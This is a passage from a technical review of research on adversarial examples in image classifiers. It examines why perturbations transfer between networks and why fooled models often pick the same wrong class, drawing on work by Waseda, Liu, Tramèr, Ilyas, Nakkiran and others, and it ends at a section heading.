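Waseda and colleagues also estimated how similar each target was to the source, using the distance between their decision boundaries. This distance had a correlation below −0.90 with the same mistake ratio, so targets whose boundaries lay closer to the source's made more of the same mistakes. To calculate it, they start from an image x and move in the direction v of the source model's non-targeted gradient:

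v = ∇ₓL(F₁(x), y) / ‖∇ₓL(F₁(x), y)‖₂

d(F, x) = the smallest ε > 0 for which F(x + ε·v) ≠ y

Dist(F₁, F₂) = the average over images of |d(F₁, x) − d(F₂, x)|

Here d(F, x) is how far one must move the image before model F misclassifies it. Dist is the average gap between the two models' distances.

Dist and transfer are linked by construction, because Dist is measured along v, which is also the direction of the one-step attack. Suppose the source's boundary is 0.3 from the image and the attack moves the image by 1.0. If the target's boundary is at 0.5, the gap between the two boundaries is 0.2 and the attack fools the target. If the target's boundary is at 1.6, the gap is 1.3 and the target keeps its correct answer. The source's distances are the same for every target, so the fooled ratio and Dist both depend on the target's distances along v.

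The definition itself makes the link close, though not exact. A target whose boundary is at 0.1 also has a gap of 0.2, although it is easier to fool than the one at 0.5. A model can also return to the correct answer further along the line. Liu and colleagues show an image for which ResNet-152 switches between right and wrong several times as the perturbation grows. The ten-step attack can also leave the line after its first step.

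Dist does not measure which class lies beyond the boundary. Two models can have boundaries at the same distance, yet one may label the altered cat "dog" and the other "frog". Dist is therefore connected with same mistakes mainly through the fooled ratio. Because the fooled ratio and the same mistake ratio correlate at 0.99, Dist must correlate similarly with both. If Dist correlated at −0.95 with the fooled ratio, for example, those two correlations alone would put its correlation with the same mistake ratio between about −0.98 and −0.90.

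The measure comes from Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, who describe distance in the adversarial direction as "directly related" to transfer. They also measured distance in two directions that don't depend on an attack, one towards the nearest test image of another class and one towards a random input that the model puts in another class. On handwritten digits and on a malware dataset, the boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than to the starting point in all three directions. For a logistic regression on the digits, the boundary was about 4 units away in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it. A repeat of Waseda and colleagues' analysis could use the two directions that don't depend on an attack to estimate similarity without building transfer into the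 estimate.

### Similarity as a common cause

Even without the shared arithmetic, a correlation across target models wouldn't show that transfer causes same mistakes. Targets that resemble the source may be both easier to fool with its examples and more likely to give the same wrong answers as the source. Some targets are probably also easier to fool whatever the source.

There is good evidence that similar designs increase transfer. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) attacked 69 ImageNet networks and tested each network's adversarial examples on the others. They measured the similarity of each pair as the logarithm of the average fooled ratio in the two directions. They then trained a model to predict this measure from 13 features of the networks' design. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer,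 mattered most, followed by choices such as the design of the input layer. Their similarity measure is itself a measure of transfer, so it can't independently explain transfer, but the design features can because they can be listed without attacking the networks.

Similarity between networks' internal activations is a less reliable guide to transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks' activations group the same inputs together. It found a possible correlation with transfer for some families, such as VGG and DenseNet, but none for ResNet. For black-box attacks, which use only a model's outputs, a decision tree predicted transfer rates accurately from the similarity scores. But the tree also received each network's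 number of layers, so it may have identified individual networks and learned how easy each one is to fool. For non-targeted attacks that use gradients, the tree's squared error was 34% larger than that of always predicting the average.

These results don't rule out similarity as a common cause. The similarity scores of the 20 networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Klause and Bunzel report that a minimal-perturbation attack transferred 93% of the time, whereas Waseda and colleagues found that such attacks hardly transferred, so the two groups may be counting success differently.

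Waseda and colleagues' targets, by contrast, included near-copies of the source as well as unrelated designs. This wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Suppose an attack fools three near-copies about 80% of the time and four other networks about 20% of the time, and the same mistake ratio is also higher for the near-copies. A line through the two clusters will fit well even if the fooled ratio and the same mistake ratio are unrelated within each cluster.

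The published CIFAR-10 plots of boundary distance include only seven target models for each source. With seven independent points, the 95% interval is about −0.99 to −0.46 for a correlation of −0.90, and 0.93 to above 0.99 for a correlation of 0.99. Several targets share an architecture, so they aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger. But Waseda and colleagues drew these plots for five source models with four attacks each, and reported the same association throughout. That makes an accidental pattern unlikely, though similarity and shared arithmetic would affect all twenty plots in the same way.

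### Later evidence

No direct replication seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2026. Large benchmarks, such as that of Wang and colleagues, don't include the wrong classes that models predicted, which a replication would need.

*Stealing the Invisible* (2024), a study of model theft, reports an apparently contrary result. It tested a range of trained networks on adversarial CIFAR-10 images and found that the wrong label varied from model to model. The variation was distinctive enough to identify a hidden model's architecture from its outputs.

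This is compatible with models often making the same mistake, because a model can be identified even if only some of its answers differ from another model's. Suppose two models give the same wrong class on 75% of the images that fool them both, independently from image to image. The chance that they match on all of 20 such images is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so a short series of images would be enough to tell them apart.

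## Do the models share a nearest wrong class?

A non-targeted attack moves an image out of its correct class in whichever direction is easiest. If a photograph of a cat lies close to the boundary with "dog" in two models, an attack on one will tend to push the image towards "dog" in both. Models trained on the same data could well have the same nearest wrong class for most images, which would explain both why attacks transfer and why fooled models make the same mistake. The evidence partly supports this. On ImageNet, fooled models mostly output classes that they already ranked highly on the unaltered image, but the main studies didn't measure how often two models share a nearest wrong class.

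In a linear classifier the nearest wrong class is easy to calculate. Each class c has a score s_c = w_c · x + b_c, where w_c holds one weight per pixel. The Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary between the true class y and a wrong class c is

distance to c = (s_y − s_c) / ‖w_y − w_c‖

Suppose the scores are 10 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 6 for "frog", so "dog" is the runner-up. If the weights for "cat" differ from those for "dog" by 6 and from those for "frog" by 10, the distances are 3/6 = 0.5 for "dog" and 4/10 = 0.4 for "frog". "Frog" is nearer, although "dog" ranks higher. The runner-up is often, but not always, the nearest wrong class.

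Gradient attacks don't calculate these distances. They follow the gradient of the loss, which for the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the true class's probability) is

∇ₓL = Σ p_c · (∇ₓs_c − ∇ₓs_y), summed over the wrong classes c

Each term points towards one wrong class and away from the true one, weighted by the probability p_c that the model gives to that wrong class. If the model gives "dog" 8% and "frog" 2%, the "dog" term has four times the weight of the "frog" term. A non-targeted attack therefore favours the classes that the source model already ranks highly, even though its objective doesn't specify any of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) found that, in practice, non-targeted attacks on pictures of cats usually produced "dog", and that the network's internal representations of cats and dogs lay close together.

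### The linear explanation

In an early version of this explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on a dataset all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights hardly depend on which part of the data it learned from, because learning algorithms generalise. In the formula above, similar weights give similar distances to each class, and so usually the same nearest wrong class.

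Goodfellow and colleagues' account also implies that adversarial examples fill broad regions. In a linear model, a perturbation can cause an error if it has a positive dot product with the gradient and is large enough. They moved an image of a 4 in the direction of the one-step attack and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores changed almost linearly with the step size ε, and the wrong predictions stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. If errors occurred only in tiny isolated pockets, a second model would be unlikely to have one in the same place.

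They also trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and combined them into an ensemble. Adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and examples made against just one member still gave it 87.9%. Examples made against one network were therefore almost as effective, but this test measured only the error rate, not which classes the networks predicted.

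The agreement counts on digits also fit the linear explanation, since they were higher for the softmax classifier, which is linear, than for the RBF network. But the RBF network is a poor control, because Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it also has a strong linear component. The models may also agree simply because some digits look alike. A 4 looks like a 9, so any accurate model would place those classes side by side, whether or not it behaves linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis doesn't account for all the mistakes that models share.

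### Nearly orthogonal gradients

If two networks both resembled the same linear classifier, their gradients on an image would point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues checked this for their five ImageNet networks by calculating the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over images, the cosines were between 0.01 and 0.04. Even among the three ResNets, they were only 0.03 or 0.04. Liu and colleagues concluded that the linear explanation, which others had tested only on small datasets, fails on ImageNet.

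Both results may be right for their own data. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) suggests that different models may have similar weights on datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Later work agrees with Liu and colleagues about ordinary networks. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes their gradient alignment as negligible, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity in what ordinary classifiers are sensitive to. Both papers report positive similarity between robust models.

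A cosine of 0.02 is small, but larger than unrelated directions would typically give. These networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size, as often negative as positive, so the average over many images would be close to zero. The networks' gradients therefore seem to share a small component. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about broad regions requires only a positive dot product and a large enough perturbation.

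A small invented example shows how much larger it has to be. Let each model's margin be the lead of the true class over the nearest wrong class, so that the model errs when its margin reaches zero:

margin of model A = 1 − u − 10p

margin of model B = 1 − u − 10q

Both models respond to changes in u, but only A responds to p and only B responds to q. Their gradients are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 1/101, or about 0.01. Yet their boundaries line up in the u direction, since both models err at a distance of 1 when the image moves in that direction alone. An attack that follows A's gradient mostly changes p, so it fools A at a distance of about 0.1 but B only at about 10.

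Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When their adversarial examples had a typical change of 1.2 to 1.6 colour steps per value, the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. When the typical change was about 23 steps, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% correctly. Random noise of the same magnitude left the five networks 67% to 86% accurate, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

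### Decision boundaries in two dimensions

Liu and colleagues also drew the boundaries. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and two directions at right angles, δ₁ and δ₂. The first was VGG-16's gradient and the second was random. They then recorded the label that each network gave to every image of the form

x + u·δ₁ + v·δ₂

where u and v are the distances moved in each direction. Each network's plot is a map of its predictions on this flat slice through the space of images, with the original photograph at the centre.

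All five networks classified the image correctly only in a central area, and the outlines of these areas were similar. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label for all three ResNets was "orange", perhaps because anemone fish are often that colour. Far from the photograph, the labels differed across networks, even among the ResNets. If the same happens with other images, networks should agree most just after an attack crosses their boundaries, and less as it goes further.

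The plots also help explain how the networks' gradients can differ while their boundaries match. A gradient describes the slope at the photograph, but the boundary's position depends on how the network responds along the whole path to it. Moving against VGG-16's gradient should make the correct class more probable, yet the networks' boundaries were much nearer in that direction than in a random one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction sharply as the image changes. VGG-16's plot also had a small hole in the correct area, a patch of errors that no other network had. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes produce the small perturbations that fool one network and don't transfer. In terms of the invented example, VGG-16 may respond to its private direction only close to the image, and to the shared direction further out.

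One photograph and one slice can't show how common any of this is. The agreement on "orange" is also between target models, and Liu and colleagues don't say that VGG-16 gave that label first. That fits their counts, in which the ResNets agreed with one another more often than with the source. Each network also gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere in the slice, so few that networks with overlapping lists would sometimes agree by chance.

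*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) drew similar plots for a small network trained to imitate several others. Within a few pixel units of the image, the small network's boundary nearly matched the attacked model's. Further out, its correct area was a tight circle, while those of the networks it had imitated were large and irregular. One-step attacks made on the small network worked well, but PGD, which travels further, worked less well.

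Whether the target makes the same mistake also depends on the boundaries between wrong classes. Waseda and colleagues plotted these boundaries and the one around the true class on CIFAR-10, along ResNet-18's gradient and a random direction. When the two models' boundaries around the true class were at similar distances along the gradient, the area where both models made the same mistake was larger. They concluded that boundaries between wrong classes can be similar too. But the plots also contained areas where the models made different mistakes, even when the models were nearly identical.

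### Shared adversarial subspaces

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many separate directions lead to an error by looking for perpendicular perturbations that each raise the source model's loss by a required amount. If every direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them (rounded down), because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions with any one vector add up to at most 1. The limit is 44 directions for α = 0.15 and 2,500 for α = 0.02, which is similar to the cosines between Liu and colleagues' networks.

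"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, for a fully connected network on MNIST and perturbations of Euclidean size 5, an average of 44.28 independent directions per image fooled the source model. Of these, 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. So the perturbations that fool the source span a subspace with many dimensions, and the two models share much of it. An attack can transfer without closely following the target's gradient if it lands in the shared part.

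Convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. The source had 15.18 on average, of which 2.24 transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method that finds smaller perturbations by staying within a region where the network is exactly linear. Between the fully connected networks, 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for the one-step attack.

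Why would models share these directions? One reason may be the position of the classes in the data. Tramèr and colleagues made a perturbation without using any model, by averaging the 3s and the 7s in MNIST and shifting each digit by the difference between the two averages, towards the other class. At a Euclidean size of 4, it had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
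|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The correct digit was still obvious to people, although some images showed a faint trace of another digit. A version for all ten digits shifts an image towards the average of one chosen wrong class. It reduced accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one.

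Training two models on the same data doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer between them, however. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can classify perfectly with it. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterward, both models were still easy to fool, but an attack on one didn't affect the other.

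None of these experiments recorded which wrong class the models predicted. With only 3s and 7s, each image has just one possible wrong class, and for the ten-digit experiments Tramèr and colleagues report only accuracy and transfer. Shared subspaces are therefore good evidence about why errors transfer at all, but only indirect evidence about why models make the same error.

### Runner-up classes on ImageNet

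*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* provides the most data on which wrong classes are close. It started with 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly, and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that were made on one network and fooled another. In 71.1% of cases, the fooled network's new label was among its top five classes for the original image. The correct class ranked first, so only four of those five were wrong classes, and a wrong class picked uniformly at random would be one of them 0.4% of the time.

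Counting only labels ranked second or third gives 59.6%. If second place was at least as common as third, the runner-up class accounts for about 30% to 60% of the errors. That makes it by far the best single guess, but at least 40% of the errors went to other classes.

The new labels were also close in meaning. In the table, the middle column shows how often a uniformly random wrong class would belong to the same group of animals as the true class:

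| Group | Classes in group | Expected from random errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% |
| Birds | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% |
| Reptiles | 36 | 3.5% | 62.8% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 0.8% | 46.9% |

ImageNet has so many dog breeds that even random errors would often land on one, so the figure for dogs is less than 7 times what chance would produce. The figures for cats and crustaceans are over 40 and over 50 times chance, respectively. Animals had considerably higher rates than man-made objects.

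Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) made these examples with targeted rather than non-targeted attacks, as they describe in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and aimed at it, trying up to five classes if the attack failed. After each step they checked whether any of the other six networks had changed its prediction, and they kept the example with the smallest perturbation that had this effect.

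The attacker's aim can't explain why the fooled networks classified dog images as another canine 84.6% of the time, because only about 13% of randomly chosen target classes would be another canine. But keeping the smallest successful perturbation favours nearby classes, because the image has only just crossed the target model's first decision boundary. A larger perturbation might have moved the image into a more distant class.

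More importantly, the study didn't count how often models made the same mistake. Two networks could each predict the class they had ranked second and still disagree, if one ranked "Norwich terrier" second and the other "cairn terrier". The result supports the geometric explanation's claim that fooled models predict a near class, but it doesn't test the claim that this class is the same for both models.

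Other results suggest that nearness is only part of the explanation. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) found that labels after an attack were mostly similar to the original in both meaning and appearance, but that in some cases the two classes had little in common except a visual pattern. In Liu and colleagues' test, which used large perturbations, "jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label for four of the five networks and the second most common for the fifth. "Jigsaw puzzle" probably wasn't the nearest class to so many different photographs. The networks may instead have been responding to the texture of the perturbation.

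### Aircraft from the same manufacturer

When all the classes look alike, an image has many wrong classes near it, and the nearest could easily differ between two models. Waseda and colleagues tested this with photographs of 100 aircraft variants. They expected the models to make different mistakes more often than on CIFAR-10, unless the perturbations pushed the images strongly towards particular classes.

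Non-targeted attacks still often caused the models to make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues also plotted the cases where the one-step attack led ResNet-18 and VGG-16 to different wrong labels, and sorted the aircraft variants by manufacturer. In most of these cases, both labels were from the same manufacturer. If ResNet-18 labelled an altered photograph as one Boeing, for example, VGG-16 tended to label it as another Boeing. This counts as complete disagreement when measuring the share of matching labels, although the two models were fooled in nearly the same direction. Some of the clustering would occur by chance, because a manufacturer with many variants collects more errors of every kind. Waseda and colleagues don't give a baseline for this.

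With targeted attacks, same mistakes were rarer (the agreement share for these two models was at most 9.8%), and different mistakes crossed from one manufacturer to another more often. The geometric explanation predicts this contrast. A non-targeted attack moves the input toward classes that are already close, and the two models are likely to share some of these. A randomly chosen target class may be far away in both models and in different directions.

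### Adversarial errors and plausible confusions

An attack that changes a model's prediction from one brown terrier to another may not have achieved much. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* argues that many transferred errors are plausible misclassifications rather than real adversarial successes. The fragility of the images gives this some support. When Ozbulak and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes within the attacks' size limit, 9,615 of the 19,025 images changed class for at least one network. Attacks on these fragile images also transferred at very different rates from attacks on the rest.

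But the wrong class nearest to an image in a model can be far from that image in reality. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, could measure closeness in reality because they used artificial images. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a short list of hidden numbers, so they could calculate the true answer for any curve and estimate how much the hidden numbers had to change before that answer changed. They call an error excusable if the image is close to the true boundary, where the correct answer changes.

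Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million curves, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Most of its ordinary errors were excusable, since 53% of them were on images within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. An attack on the pixels reduced accuracy to 12.86%, and the images it succeeded on were no closer to the true boundary than average. When they instead changed the hidden numbers, so that every altered image was still a properly drawn curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the remaining errors tended to be on difficult curves.

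This task has only two classes, so every error falls in the nearest wrong class and any two fooled models make the same mistake. But most of the errors from the pixel attack were blatant. So even on ImageNet, a label from the target's top five doesn't show that the confusion was reasonable.

No one can calculate the true boundary between two breeds of dog, so a test on photographs has to be less direct. It could count only errors that move an image out of its broad group of classes. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups and designs its attack to push images out of their group. The same kind of grouping could be used to measure agreement between models. In the ImageNet data above, 8,205 of the adversarial examples made from canines were classified as non-canines. If two models chose the same wrong class for these far more often than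 chance, resemblance between breeds could not be the reason.

People could also help check whether an altered image resembles the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) briefly showed people altered images. The resemblance is probably real if people who glimpse an image tend to make the same mistake as the models, but probably not if they still see a dog where the models agree on "jigsaw puzzle".

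Whether models share a nearest wrong class is easier to test. The test is to record each model's runner-up class on the original images, then compare the agreement share between images where the two runner-up classes match and images where they differ. The geometric explanation predicts a much higher share where they match. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Waseda and colleagues reports this comparison, but it needs no new attack, only the models' scores on the unaltered images.

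## Does the perturbation contain features of the wrong class that both models use?

An adversarial perturbation looks like noise to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it contains real patterns of the wrong class, which people don't notice but which help classifiers identify the class. If separately trained models learn the same patterns, an attack that inserts the ones for "dog" should make all of them classify the image as a dog. There is strong evidence that perturbations can contain such patterns, and fairly good evidence that ordinary classifiers share them. But some perturbations, mostly small ones, fool one network without containing anything that other networks respond to.

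### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image:

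average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might score +1 or −1 and match the label on 90% of photographs. The average of y · f(x), the label times the score, is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the texture is very useful. But if an attacker can reverse it on any photograph with a change of two brightness steps, they can lower the average to −1 by reversing it wherever it matches the label.

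Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive texture that nobody can see. Models trained on similar data are therefore likely to learn many of the same non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses these features in one model will reverse them in the others too. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this is why Tramèr and colleagues' networks shared so many adversarial directions.

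Shared features don't by themselves imply the same mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's score for each class is the visible evidence plus w times the fragile evidence, where w is how heavily the model relies on fragile patterns. A photograph of a cat has visible evidence of 3 and fragile evidence of 2 for "cat", and no evidence for anything else. Two attacks each change the fragile evidence by 6 units in total:

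| Image | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 + 2w | 0 | 0 |
| "Cat" evidence lowered by 3, "dog" evidence raised by 3 | 3 − w | 3w | 0 |
| "Cat" evidence lowered by 6 | 3 − 4w | 0 | 0 |

Both attacks fool every model with w above 0.75 and no others, so their fooled ratios are identical. When the attack adds "dog" evidence, every fooled model outputs "dog". When it only removes "cat" evidence, "dog" and "frog" tie, and each model's output depends on small differences that the example leaves out. Under the feature account, fooled models should therefore make the same mistake only if attacks insert patterns of a particular wrong class. Gradient attacks should do this, since they also raise the scores of wrong classes. They may also insert patterns of several wrong classes at once, which a later section uses to explain why models make different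 mistakes.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether perturbations contain patterns of a particular class, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images in which only the perturbation matched the label. On CIFAR-10 the procedure was:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a class t and use 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 output t. The perturbation has a Euclidean size of at most 0.5, which typically changes a colour value by about 2 of its 255 steps.
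3. Label the altered image as t, whatever it shows.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled images alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

They picked t in two ways. In one version they chose t at random, so a picture's label was unrelated to what it showed. In the other they shifted every label to the next class on the list, so all the cats were labeled "deer" and all the deer were labeled "dog". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal.

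| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equal in size, so guessing would score 10%. In the random version, a network trained only on mislabelled pictures classified most ordinary photographs correctly. It must have learned, in some sense, what a dog looks like from pictures of cats, ships and frogs perturbed towards "dog".

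In the random version, a perturbation can also slightly change the visible features, and a network could learn from that change. Gabriel Goh estimated in a published comment that this yields only a small amount of accuracy. The shifted version is a stricter test because the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from visible content would label real cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The network gave the correct class to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%.

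A control experiment reversed this result. Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust model, whose predictions hardly change in response to such small changes in the image. The new network then gave the correct class to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. The perturbations contained no useful pattern, so the network learned from the visible content instead.

Resemblance between classes, the explanation in the previous section, can't account for these results. The attacker picked t at random or by a fixed rule, so t was seldom the class nearest to the image. The two explanations are still compatible, since two classes may lie close together in a model partly because they share fragile patterns.

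The experiment shows that one network's perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of class t, and that a second network can learn these patterns when it has nothing better to learn from. But it doesn't show that a second network would rely on them after training on ordinary photographs, where it could also use features such as fur and ears.

### Architectures that learn the patterns well

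Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the images with shifted labels, which they had made using a ResNet-50, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks with the same architectures. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool.

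One would expect this if some architectures are better than others at picking up the patterns that a ResNet-50 uses. At the suggestion of Preetum Nakkiran, a critic of the account, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the second network output the chosen class, and the relation held. This test bears more directly on why fooled models make the same mistake, because a pattern that merely confused the second network would not have counted.

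Five architectures are a small sample, though, and all the perturbations came from one source model. Some architectures may both learn better from any difficult dataset and be easier to fool, whatever the source. Repeating the comparison with perturbations from a very different network would help rule this out. If the shared-feature account is right, the ranking should change, with the architectures most similar to the new source at the top.

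### Why a network can learn from perturbations alone

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that thousands of faint patterns can outweigh what the pictures plainly show in a simple network with one hidden layer. Their proof covers two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. It assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another, meaning that their dot products are close to zero.

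Under these conditions, an earlier theorem shows that the trained network classifies an image z by the sign of a weighted sum over the N training images:

w · z, where w = Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ

The weights λₙ are positive. The quickest way to push any image towards a class t is then to move it along w:

perturbation = ε · t · w / ‖w‖

The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training images, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. If the weights are equal in size and the classes have the same number of images, it is the difference between the two class averages. This is almost exactly the direction in which Tramèr and colleagues shifted their 3s and 7s.

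Now train a second network on the perturbed images with their new labels tₙ. If its training images are also nearly at right angles, it too classifies by a weighted sum, with new weights λ′ₙ. Substituting the perturbed images into that sum gives two parts:

Σ λ′ₙ tₙ (xₙ · z) + ε · (Σ λ′ₙ) · (w · z) / ‖w‖

The first part comes from the visible pictures. With random labels, its terms are as often positive as negative, so they largely cancel. The second part comes from the perturbations, and each of its terms contains the label twice, once in the perturbation and once as the training label. Since tₙ · tₙ is always 1, all N terms push the output towards the first network's answer. For a test image weakly related to all the training images, the second part outgrows the first by a factor of about √N, so with enough training images the second network gives the same answer as the first.

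The cancellation can fail if a test image strongly resembles a few training images, because their wrong labels then dominate. The proof also requires the size of the perturbations to be at most proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of training images. The perturbations must therefore shrink as the training set grows, but those used in practical attacks don't.

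Kumano and colleagues also ran the relabelling experiment on three datasets with larger, convolutional networks. In one version they added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, to make sure that no useful content could leak in from the pictures. A photograph of a frog that they relabelled "horse", for instance, might have a horse in the background. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for perturbations limited in Euclidean size:

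| Dataset | Photographs, random labels | Photographs, shifted labels | Noise, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

Guessing would score about 10%. On the two simpler datasets, the networks learned something from perturbed noise without ever seeing a real image. On CIFAR-10 they learned nothing from it, perhaps because noise is too unlike photographs for the patterns learned from one to apply to the other. Training on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels still gave 54.9% accuracy when the perturbations changed only a few pixels.

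Their second proof, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the assumption about right angles and allows any data, any perturbation size and any length of training, but it requires a very wide hidden layer. The number of units must grow with the square of the number of pixel values. A network this wide is almost linear because its internal state hardly changes during training. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder. Images similar to the one under attack get more weight, and the remainder matters less as the number of pixels and the training time increase. The two networks provably agree on an input if it is far enough from certain boundaries and the signs of two such sums meet a further condition.

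Both proofs cover two classes, so they can't show which of several wrong classes a fooled model will choose. They do suggest why different models would share the patterns, because the sum depends on the training images and hardly at all on the network's random starting parameters. If the theory fully described deep networks, two networks trained on the same images would have nearly parallel gradients, but Liu and colleagues found gradients almost at right angles on ImageNet. Deep networks must therefore differ from the theory in some important way. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns are sums of raw images, while deep networks usually respond to more abstract features.

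Neither proof explains why a network would mainly learn non-robust features when robust ones are available. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) explains this for a two-layer convolutional network and more than two classes. It assumes that in images, robust features are sparse and non-robust ones are dense, and proves that ordinary training on such images mainly learns the non-robust ones. It doesn't prove that real images have this structure.

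### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran's objection, in a 2019 comment titled *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, was that an adversarial example needn't contain any useful feature. He constructed some that fool the source model and leave other models unaffected. The method, as Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, adds a second term to the targeted attack:

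minimise L(source model on x′, t) + L(ensemble on x′, y)

The ensemble is a group of networks trained in the same way as the source. The first term pushes the source towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the ensemble predicting the true class y. The attack succeeds nearly every time. In Crawford and colleagues' version, 98.1% of the examples made the source output t. If t's features were the only way to fool the source, the two terms would conflict and the attack would usually fail.

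Adversarial examples designed not to transfer are useless as training data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with ordinary adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, the new networks reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels, somewhat below the original results. With examples designed not to transfer, they reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve, which matches Nakkiran's earlier finding.

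Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause. They also counted it in favour of their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that don't transfer don't contain features that a new network can learn. That seems right, because the result strengthens the link between features and transfer even though it refutes the idea that every adversarial example works by inserting features. The result doesn't show how often an ordinary attack, with no second term, produces each kind of perturbation.

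Some other accounts also place the weakness in the network rather than the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), for example, attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### How many examples rely on features?

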